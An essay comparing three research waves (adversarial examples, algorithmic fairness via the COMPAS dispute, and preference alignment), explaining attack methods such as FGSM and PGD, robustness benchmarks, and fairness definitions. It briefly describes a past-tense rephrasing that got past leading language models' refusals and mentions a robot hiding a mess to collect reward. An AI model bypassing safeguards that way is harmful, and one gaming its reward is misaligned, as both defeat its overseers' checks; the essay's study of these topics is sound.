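# Adversarial examples, algorithmic fairness and preference alignment: three academic research waves compared

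## Three research waves and the questions a comparison must answer

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2014, three worries about these programs have each led to a research wave, meaning a rapid rise in academic papers on one problem, with shared definitions, datasets and measures of success. The worries were that small deliberate changes to an input could make a program give wrong answers, that automated decisions could discriminate, and that language models would not do what their users wanted.

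Adversarial examples came first. In late 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and several co-authors found that they could make a good image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is any input altered or designed to make a model err. Researchers feared that attackers could doctor a road sign so that a car's camera misread it, or get a malicious file past a filter. Many were at least as bothered by the implication that models could do well on standard tests while evidently working differently from people. At the end of 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a fast method for making such images, and the number of papers grew through the rest of the decade and into the 2020s.

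The fairness wave started in May 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts consult to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores much more often than white defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both statements could be true at once, and the dispute attracted mathematicians. Papers on algorithmic fairness multiplied from 2016, and by 2018 the field had its own conference.

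A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which differs from answering a question helpfully or declining to explain how to make a poison. Preference alignment is further training meant to make the model give the answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer in comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 drew researchers to the field. They also needed a model to work on, and Meta's Llama, released in February 2023, performed nearly as well as the leading models and ran on regular computers. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) credit such open models with reviving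 academic work. The number of papers on preference alignment has grown quickly since.

A comparison must answer three questions about each wave. Did researchers turn their concern into something they could measure? Did better scores mean less of the harm people feared? How much of the work later reached people who study severe AI risks?

### Why a benchmark suits academic work

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to rank methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adds a public leaderboard to this definition and gives MNIST as an example. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which a model must identify. Researchers train the model on one part of the data and test it on another, and the score is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the field treats MNIST as solved.

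The arrangement began as a way for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to judge the work it funded. For decades it had paid AI researchers without being able to assess their progress. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which programme managers went by a speaker's body language and perspiration. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a contest. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly from recordings new to every entrant would win the grant, and everyone had to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The BBN model won again the next year, by a clear margin and against more competitors.

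Benchmarks appeal to doctoral students because somebody else has already chosen the question, collected the data and defined success, so the project has an end. They also give reviewers a score to compare with last year's. That matters more in a young field than in an old one. The senior language-processing researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a "higher trust" community before benchmarks, in which people who knew one another decided what was good. A topic that draws in thousands of strangers within a few years has no such community. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues.

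A test score supports narrower conclusions than readers tend to draw from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for a test score to estimate a model's error on new data: the test data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. Any larger claim takes the form M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the desired conclusion, and A is the further assumptions that the researcher has to state and defend. Even comparisons between methods can be unreliable. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning should centre on ideas instead of scores, collects evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can be much larger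 than a reported gain.

Assumption A is questionable in all three waves. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails rather than drawing them at random. Arrest records are an imperfect guide to who committed offences. A person who picks the better of two answers on a screen may think differently after acting on it. Whether higher scores meant less harm depends on assumptions of this sort, so it cannot be determined from a leaderboard.

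### A bandwagon in cancer research and a monoculture in machine learning

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura asked why so many established researchers changed direction at once, even though switching required money and time for new equipment, staff and skills. Using interviews and laboratory observation through 1986, she traced the spread in the United States of the idea that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. She calls such an episode a bandwagon, in which many people, laboratories and organisations put their resources into a single approach.

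In her account, a persuasive theory also needed doable problems, ones that fit a laboratory's existing tools, skills and rewards. Oncogene researchers posed questions that others could investigate with recombinant DNA techniques (ways of cutting, copying and moving genes). Laboratories could already handle these questions or cheaply learn to, and the questions satisfied the audiences who mattered, including funders.

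Fujimura calls the theory and the techniques together a standardized package, and much of her paper is about how the package physically got from one laboratory to another. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order. One group had so many requests for its gene probes (pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene) that a technician spent all their time making and mailing them, until the group handed the stock to a national repository. Each probe came with a hypothesis built in, because someone had already decided which gene was worth looking for. One researcher told Fujimura that the obvious next steps were to identify the protein, clone the gene and sequence it.

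The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining the field mainly because others had joined. For many newcomers, the decision did not depend on whether the work would lead to a cure. A graduate student who had left cellular immunology repeated his professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it."

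Oncogene research later produced treatments, so this is not a story of failure, though Fujimura's data stop too early to show what patients gained. Trastuzumab, a breast-cancer drug that US regulators approved in 1998, targets the protein that one such gene encodes. Career motives can explain why a field grows without showing whether it works.

Koch and Peterson cite Fujimura on doable problems but are more interested in what happens once a field has them. They argue that benchmarking sped up machine learning research and narrowed it. Most sciences judge a result slowly and on several grounds, such as accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost. A leaderboard usually ranks on predictive accuracy alone. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest course is to improve the current best method slightly. After a large neural network won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a big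 collection of labelled photographs, the number of papers on neural networks grew rapidly while output on rival methods stayed flat. Because the field was growing exponentially, the rival methods' share of it shrank. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one crop.

Their own chronology complicates the argument, as they partly concede. Benchmarks spread from the late 1980s, and for some 25 years several families of methods did well on them. The field narrowed when graphics processors and very large datasets gave one family an advantage, and when the companies that owned the data took over the lead from government. Scoring seems to produce a monoculture only when combined with money and hardware. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also defends the practice, concluding that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet,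 they did," even though it grants most of the ethical case against them.

Fujimura's account suggests that a wave will follow the arrival of a package (a shared dataset, downloadable code, a standard attack or formula) more closely than the seriousness of the concern. Recruits should come from neighbouring topics where researchers already have the equipment. The package she studied also brought together virologists, molecular biologists and funders, so ideas and people should move readily between communities. Koch and Peterson's argument suggests that researchers will work on whatever raises the score, neglect parts of the concern that have no metric, and contribute little to fields that measure success differently. The two accounts therefore lead to opposite expectations about severe AI risks.

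Neither account can simply be applied to these three waves. Fujimura says in a footnote that the role of such packages in other bandwagons is an empirical question, and Koch and Peterson end their history in 2021, before preference alignment took off. Robustness and fairness scores also complicate the monoculture thesis, because they gave a field that ranked by accuracy something else to rank by. This may have loosened the monoculture, or it may only have extended the habit of ranking to new subjects.

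### Absorption, relabelling and safetywashing

A safety framing presents research as a way to prevent harm from AI systems. Absorption goes further than framing and happens when ordinary academic researchers restate a worry about harm as the kind of problem their field studies. For example, anger about bail decisions becomes a comparison of error rates between groups. Researchers then run experiments they would not otherwise have run.

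Relabelling takes less effort, because a group carries on as before and rewrites only the introductions to its papers. Vincent DeVita, director of the National Cancer Institute, candidly described something close to this to Fujimura. He told her that members of Congress would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics but paid attention to oncogenes, so he used oncogenes to sell the institute's general programme. Some of the scientists on that budget were, as he put it, "tripping on oncogenes but looking for something else." A fair test for relabelling is whether the group would have run the same experiments if the worry had never arisen. Outsiders can seldom apply that test with confidence, and keyword counts don't distinguish relabelled papers from papers on work that changed, so they probably overstate absorption by an unknown amount.

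Safetywashing means presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model that does better on a robustness test, as it does on every other test, and announce a safety advance. The robustness problem may still be real, and the researchers who devised the test may have acted in good faith. Researchers in a wave can take up a concern honestly and still produce scores that others later use for safetywashing.

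### Four channels of feedback

Risk-focused work is research on severe or catastrophic harm from AI, such as loss of control over a system or its use to kill large numbers of people. Feedback is the people, methods, findings and professional practices that move from a research wave into that work.

People move when someone who trained in one of the waves takes up risk-focused questions. A method moves when, for example, researchers adapt an algorithm for fooling image classifiers to search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Findings can move without any code or people, since a proof that two reasonable demands on a system conflict can change how a risk researcher thinks. Practices are professional habits, such as letting outsiders audit a system or writing down its known limits before release.

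Some of these are easier to trace than others. Author lists record careers, and citations and software record the use of methods. But a finding may change minds without being cited, and an auditing habit could have come from accountancy or aviation as easily as from fairness research. Even when a researcher clearly moves between fields, the wave's influence can be ambiguous. Someone who goes from adversarial examples to loss of control may have learned to care about AI risk along the way, or may have cared all along and chosen robustness because it was publishable. The wave supplied the interest only in the first case, though it may have supplied the training in both.

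### Different starting points

The three waves started from different places, although comparing them in this way assumes otherwise. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to give ordinary machine-learning researchers a list of problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They explained the five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker (side effects), or cover up a mess to collect its reward (reward hacking). It has to learn what to throw away when it can only occasionally ask people (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in a power socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

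Fairness and security are not on that list but appear near the end, among "related problems", alongside privacy, abuse, transparency and policy, each with a single question. Amodei and colleagues call these related topics urgent and expect them to overlap with their own. They also cite the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy outside their discussion of security. But their references for fairness and security date back to 2008 and 2010, to work on data mining and computer security that did not depend on a theory of AI accidents. Six authors cannot speak for a field, but these six wanted allies and had little reason to define their own area too narrowly.

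Preference learning has different origins. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems, is about training a system when it is too expensive to judge its behaviour properly very often, and learning from a limited number of human comparisons is one response. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on training agents from such comparisons. Christiano had been writing about the control of AI since 2015 and had support from a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The researchers who arrived after ChatGPT did not need to share any of this background, just as Fujimura's newcomers did not need to hope for a cure.

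"Absorbed a safety framing" means something different in each wave. With adversarial examples, machine learning took over a worry from computer security, along with a puzzle about its own models. With fairness, it took over a worry about discrimination from journalists, lawyers and the people affected by the scores. Preference alignment was the only case in which it took over a problem from researchers who already had long-term AI safety in mind, and some of them had been inviting it to. To make the problem practical to work on, *Concrete Problems* sets aside talk of superintelligence as needlessly speculative, picks questions "ready for experimentation today", and proposes a suite of toy environments that could serve as a benchmark.

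This affects how to count feedback. When risk-focused researchers adopt a method from preference alignment, they are partly taking back ideas that originated in their own field, so their adoption of a method from fairness research would be a clearer sign of influence. It also limits the grounds for criticizing a wave. Fairness researchers did not set out to prevent catastrophes, so if little of their work reached the people who try to, that is not evidence that they failed to reduce discrimination.

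## How adversarial examples became a robustness score

### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the wave with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which was not about security. They reported two findings about image classifiers that surprised them. Single units inside a network seemed no more meaningful than random mixtures of units, and the researchers could make a network mislabel any picture they tried by changing it very slightly.

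To find the changes, they took an image x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label while every pixel stayed within its valid range. An exact answer is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. They used this method to make AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches.

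Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial images also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested one network on the other's adversarial examples. It misclassified 5.9% of them, and 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

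The paper asks how a network that does well on new images could fail on near-copies of images it classifies correctly. It doesn't mention an attacker or any harm.

### Why tiny changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were too linear. Many people had blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of the functions that the networks learn.

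Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose an attacker can move each input up or down by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this moves the score by ε × m × n.

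CIFAR-10, the dataset on which most of this research took place, consists of small colour pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 inputs. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and let the attacker change each input by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The score moves by

(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

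No single input visibly changes, since each has moved by about 3% of its range. But if the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in the right answer for a picture that scored 0.5 falls from 62% to about 39%. An attacker who picked the directions at random would barely change the score, because the changes would mostly cancel. If every weight were exactly 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.017. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the weights, and it grows with the number of inputs even if the limit on each stays the same.

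Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as if it were linear close to a given image. In place of the weights they used the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would most increase the network's error. The attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method, adds

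η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error measure used in training, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. Laboratories already computed gradients of this sort thousands of times in any training run, and the attack needs only one more. On CIFAR-10, with a rather larger ε of 0.1, it gave a good network an error rate of 87%.

The same shortcut made adversarial training practical as a defence. In this method, the developer keeps generating fresh adversarial examples against the current network and trains it on them with their correct labels. This cut one MNIST network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the result given in the abstract is a small improvement on *unaltered* digits. The paper discusses an adversary and the damage it can do as terms in a mathematical game, and doesn't describe a real attacker with a motive such as theft.

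In Fujimura's terms, this was close to a complete package, with a theory that fits on one page, a technique that runs on existing equipment, and a next experiment that any graduate student could think of. The technique has lasted better than the theory. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so the linear explanation implies that few boundaries lie between an image and its adversarial copy. When *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this, the path between the two crossed many regions, and the fast gradient direction crossed more of them than random directions did. Theorists are still looking for a general account, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). People kept using the attack because it works whether or not the original explanation was right.

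### The security researchers who were there already

People had been trying to fool classifiers for money long before 2013. Spammers misspelled words that filters flagged, and malware authors rewrote their programs to get past detectors. A research community had studied both, along with attacks on network intrusion detectors. Neither founding paper cites any of this work.

Some researchers later acknowledged the older tradition. Nicholas Carlini, who became known for breaking other people's defences, published a reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018) that starts with *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and co-authors, who came from the security side. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also credits Biggio's group alongside Szegedy's. But most papers in the wave grew out of the image puzzle, and so they treated the attacker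 as someone who receives a photograph and may alter it a little. A spammer, by contrast, starts from what he wants to sell and writes whatever message will get through.

### From a worry to an objective function

By 2017 the security motive was explicit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) open *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They complain that earlier defences lacked a clear statement of what they guaranteed, then give such a statement in three steps.

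They start by fixing what the attacker may do, as a set S of allowed perturbations. For images, S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball, one of a family of ℓp balls that differ in how they measure the size of a change. The next step is the attacker's problem. For a given image, find the perturbation δ in S that makes the network's error L as large as possible. The last is the defender's problem, which is to choose the parameters θ so that the average of these worst cases is as small as possible:

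min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E denotes the average over images x and their labels y. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner "max". The formula put attack and defence research in one frame, since every attack is an attempt at the inner problem and adversarial training is an attempt at the whole. It also gave a definite meaning to success. If the worst-case error is close to zero, no allowed attack works, including those that nobody has invented yet.

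Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small fast-gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves S, moves back to the nearest point inside. This search might easily miss the worst perturbation, so they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final errors were nearly all alike. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. Applying the formula's mathematical guarantee to an actual network therefore relies on this experimental pattern and a conjecture.

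Their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with pixel changes limited to eight brightness steps, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. They called this "still far from satisfactory" but wrote that their findings overall "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach".

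Absorption happens here within a few pages. The introduction discusses cars and malware, but the CIFAR-10 experiments test whether a model can withstand changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel in thumbnail pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They wrote that S, the set of allowed changes, should capture which images look alike to people, and left better versions of it to future work. Later papers mostly kept defining S as a ball of small pixel changes around each image.

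### A standard attack and a leaderboard

The natural score for a robustness benchmark is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fools the model on 40 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound. This is a problem in a competitive field, because a team that tests its own defence with a weak attack reports a higher score. Many teams did this, usually unintentionally, and later re-evaluations showed that dozens of published defences were less robust than reported.

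AutoAttack removes most of the discretion by running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced it in 2020. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different measures of error. A third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The last, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, so it can expose defences that only make gradients useless. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

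In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on this test. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10 and allows each colour value to change by at most 8/255. They took this limit from earlier papers, on the grounds that such a change should never alter the true label. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of trusting submitted figures. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the lower score goes in a separate column. Anyone can download the leading models, and scoring a new one takes a single line of code.

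RobustBench also limits which defences it admits, excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization procedure for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually obstruct the attack without making the model more robust, and that each one needs a custom attack to test it properly. They admit that the rule may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax it when somebody finds a reliable standard test. Until then, the rule gives researchers a practical reason to drop unusual ideas that it would exclude.

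According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The paper criticizes it for listing only robust models, because readers then cannot see how much accuracy on unaltered inputs each defence loses compared with an ordinary model. The newest robust models have narrowed this gap, but it remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

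### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the size of the change but not who is attacking, what they want, or whether they have an easier way to get it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, made this complaint in detail in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty defence papers with essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may perturb it within a small ball. In their view, these papers studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

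To show what a security concern would look like, they classified attackers by goal (any error or one particular error), knowledge of the model, whether the attacker or defender moves first, how often the two play, and, above all, what the attacker may submit. They looked for a realistic case of each kind of permitted input.

| What the attacker may submit | A case from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
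| A given input, with changes no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Disguising a banned visitor's face from a camera while guards look on |
| Any input that delivers a required content or function | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
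| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard rules most closely match the empty row. In the other cases, attackers don't need to be subtle. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

Gilmer and colleagues then went through the examples that defence papers gave as motivation. The most popular was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray that overexposes the number plate in photographs. If a forger gets a cash machine to misread a cheque, a bank clerk can still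 notice the discrepancy.

Their most uncomfortable example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images, hoping the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' defence, for example, raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. The fast gradient method fools most undefended models on demand, whereas mistakes on ordinary images are harder to predict. He wanted developers to weigh the two kinds of error by estimating how often attackers will appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model is worth its loss of everyday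 accuracy only if attackers who follow the standard rules are present at least 7.1% of the time. That seems the right way to frame the question, though hardly anyone had an estimate of how often attackers would be present.

The ℓp ball also doesn't match what people see as a small change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change by any ℓp measure. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best available under the standard rules, by altering only the background around each digit. The network's accuracy fell to zero, though a person could still read every digit. Drawing a random straight line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. These attacks went beyond the changes the network was trained to resist, so they don't refute its score, but they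 show that the score is a poor guide to how the network performs against a less restricted attacker.

The rules can mislead even inside the ball, because they assume that no allowed change alters the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) looked for the opposite failure on MNIST, where a change within the limit makes a person see a different digit but the model keeps its original answer. Models trained to withstand the usual attacks were more prone to this mistake, because they had learned to ignore changes that mattered.

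Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers either start from a real system and its attackers or present their work as basic machine learning research, without claiming that it improves security.

### Whether a toy problem is worth solving

Defenders of the norm-ball game mostly concede that it is a toy. Goodfellow called it one in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, and compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories. He thought it clear and difficult enough for basic research, but "not a current, applied security problem". Gilmer and colleagues write that the game in the 2014 paper was always intended as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. That intention is clearer in their account than in the 2014 paper itself.

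The best defence of the toy problem is that it is a necessary test. An attacker who may make any change that preserves an image's content may also make a tiny one, so a model's robust accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than its score on the toy problem. A field that cannot solve the toy problem therefore has no hope of solving the larger one. Croce and colleagues call robustness of this kind "necessary but not sufficient". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls it the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. It adds that nobody can write down a formula for whether a changed image means the same to a person, so a more realistic game would lose the precision that made progress measurable. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues still considered the toy problem largely unsolved, and argued that the corresponding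 problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The logic is sound only for attackers who can make the tiny changes. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set individual pixel values in a car's camera, and may know nothing about the model that processes the image. A product can also be safe without a robust classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a phone can check a depth map of the face as well as the photograph, and that a voice assistant can announce each command it receives. A low score shows that a model is fragile against a well-informed attacker with full control of the input. Whether that makes a product dangerous depends on what real attackers can do and what other safeguards the product has, which the score does not measure.

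A test that models need to pass can still be a poor training target. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best methods more or less optimized the score directly, and that the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Croce and colleagues cite several studies in which some of the robustness did extend. They could both be right if it carries over to some kinds of attack and not others. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, list changes of colour, bad weather and printed patches among the things that can defeat models with good scores on the ball.

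Schwinn and colleagues nevertheless want research on language models to become more like the toy problem. They attribute the slow progress on images largely to careless evaluation and a narrow pursuit of benchmark numbers, and they value the old rules for being tractable, even if incomplete. They suggest testing whether an attack makes the model produce a slur or reveal a hidden key, rather than whether it makes the model "harmful", which requires a judge whose verdicts people may dispute. They also give the main objection to their proposal, which is that people found a weakness the automated attacks had missed. Putting a forbidden request in the past tense got past the refusals of most leading models of the time.

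## How discrimination by algorithms became a set of fairness metrics

### Two readings of one table

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that set off the fairness wave, compared two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted from a hardware store and had served time for armed robbery. The county's COMPAS scores rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

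Such a score could influence whether a judge released someone before trial, and defendants could not check it. COMPAS drew on 137 questions, but its vendor, Northpointe, told ProPublica that the exact calculations were proprietary.

The reporters described their own test in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial and looked up each name and date of birth in the court records. Anyone arrested for a new offence within two years counted as a reoffender. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as "higher risk". These are their counts for the two largest groups:

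| Defendants | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica calculated percentages within each row of the table, which groups defendants by whether they were arrested again. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants.

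Northpointe read the table by column, comparing defendants who had received the same rating. Of the Black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% (1,369 of 2,174) were arrested again, compared with 59% of the white defendants with that rating. The score therefore predicted about equally well for both groups, though a higher-risk rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by outside researchers, also defended COMPAS and accused ProPublica of faulty statistics.

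*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in ProPublica's data. Among people followed for less than two years, the reporters kept those who had reoffended and dropped the rest. This raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its case, so it doesn't settle the argument between the two sides, who divided the same number of wrongly flagged people by different totals.

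### Similar people or equal groups

Computer scientists had been working on discrimination for several years by then. The best-known early definition of fairness is in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues posted in 2011 and presented at a conference in 2012. The paper's motivating example was a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. A credit card company used the segments to decide which cards to show each visitor, and could have steered members of minorities towards worse cards.

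Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, they required

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

d measures how different the two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of seeing the better card may differ by at most ten percentage points. The company can pursue any goal within that limit, and a computer can efficiently find the best policy for that goal.

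Choosing the measure d is the hard moral question, because somebody has to decide which differences between people matter. Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose the measure and keep it open to public discussion. They acknowledged that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their scheme. The survey *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the same difficulty as a reason the definition is hard to apply.

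Individual fairness was an excellent theory without what Fujimura calls a doable problem, because researchers had no ready-made d, the measure of how similar two people are for a given task. Most later work instead compared groups, which requires only a column in the dataset recording each person's group.

### Three definitions

Let A be the group a person belongs to, Y what actually happens (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not) and Ŷ the model's yes-or-no prediction. **Demographic parity** requires the model to say yes equally often in both groups:

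P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". In ProPublica's table, COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 24 percentage points.

A model can fail demographic parity even if its data omits race, because other columns may reveal it. A model can also satisfy demographic parity while treating people badly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats an objection from Dwork and colleagues that a bank could lend to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. When the outcome is more common in one group, demographic parity also rules out a model that predicts perfectly.

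Their alternative, **equalized odds**, compares people who turned out the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This condition makes false positive rates equal across groups when y = 0 and true positive rates equal when y = 1. ProPublica's complaint was, in effect, that COMPAS violates it. The groups' false positive rates, measured among people with no new arrest, differ by 21 points, and their true positive rates, measured among the rest, differ by 20. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies the rule only to people with the good outcome. Under this version, people who would repay a bank loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

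**Calibration within groups** is about what a score means. If S is a score expressed as a probability, then for every value s and each group a,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

Calibration requires that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. Otherwise a judge would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Northpointe defended COMPAS with a simpler, related rule called predictive parity, which requires high-risk ratings to be correct equally often in both groups.

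Hardt and colleagues also proposed a fix that changes only how a trained model's output becomes a decision. It uses different cutoffs for different groups and, where necessary, a weighted coin toss. For a yes-or-no model, finding the best adjustment is a small optimization problem with four unknowns. Solving it requires the predictions, outcomes and group labels, but no knowledge of how the model works.

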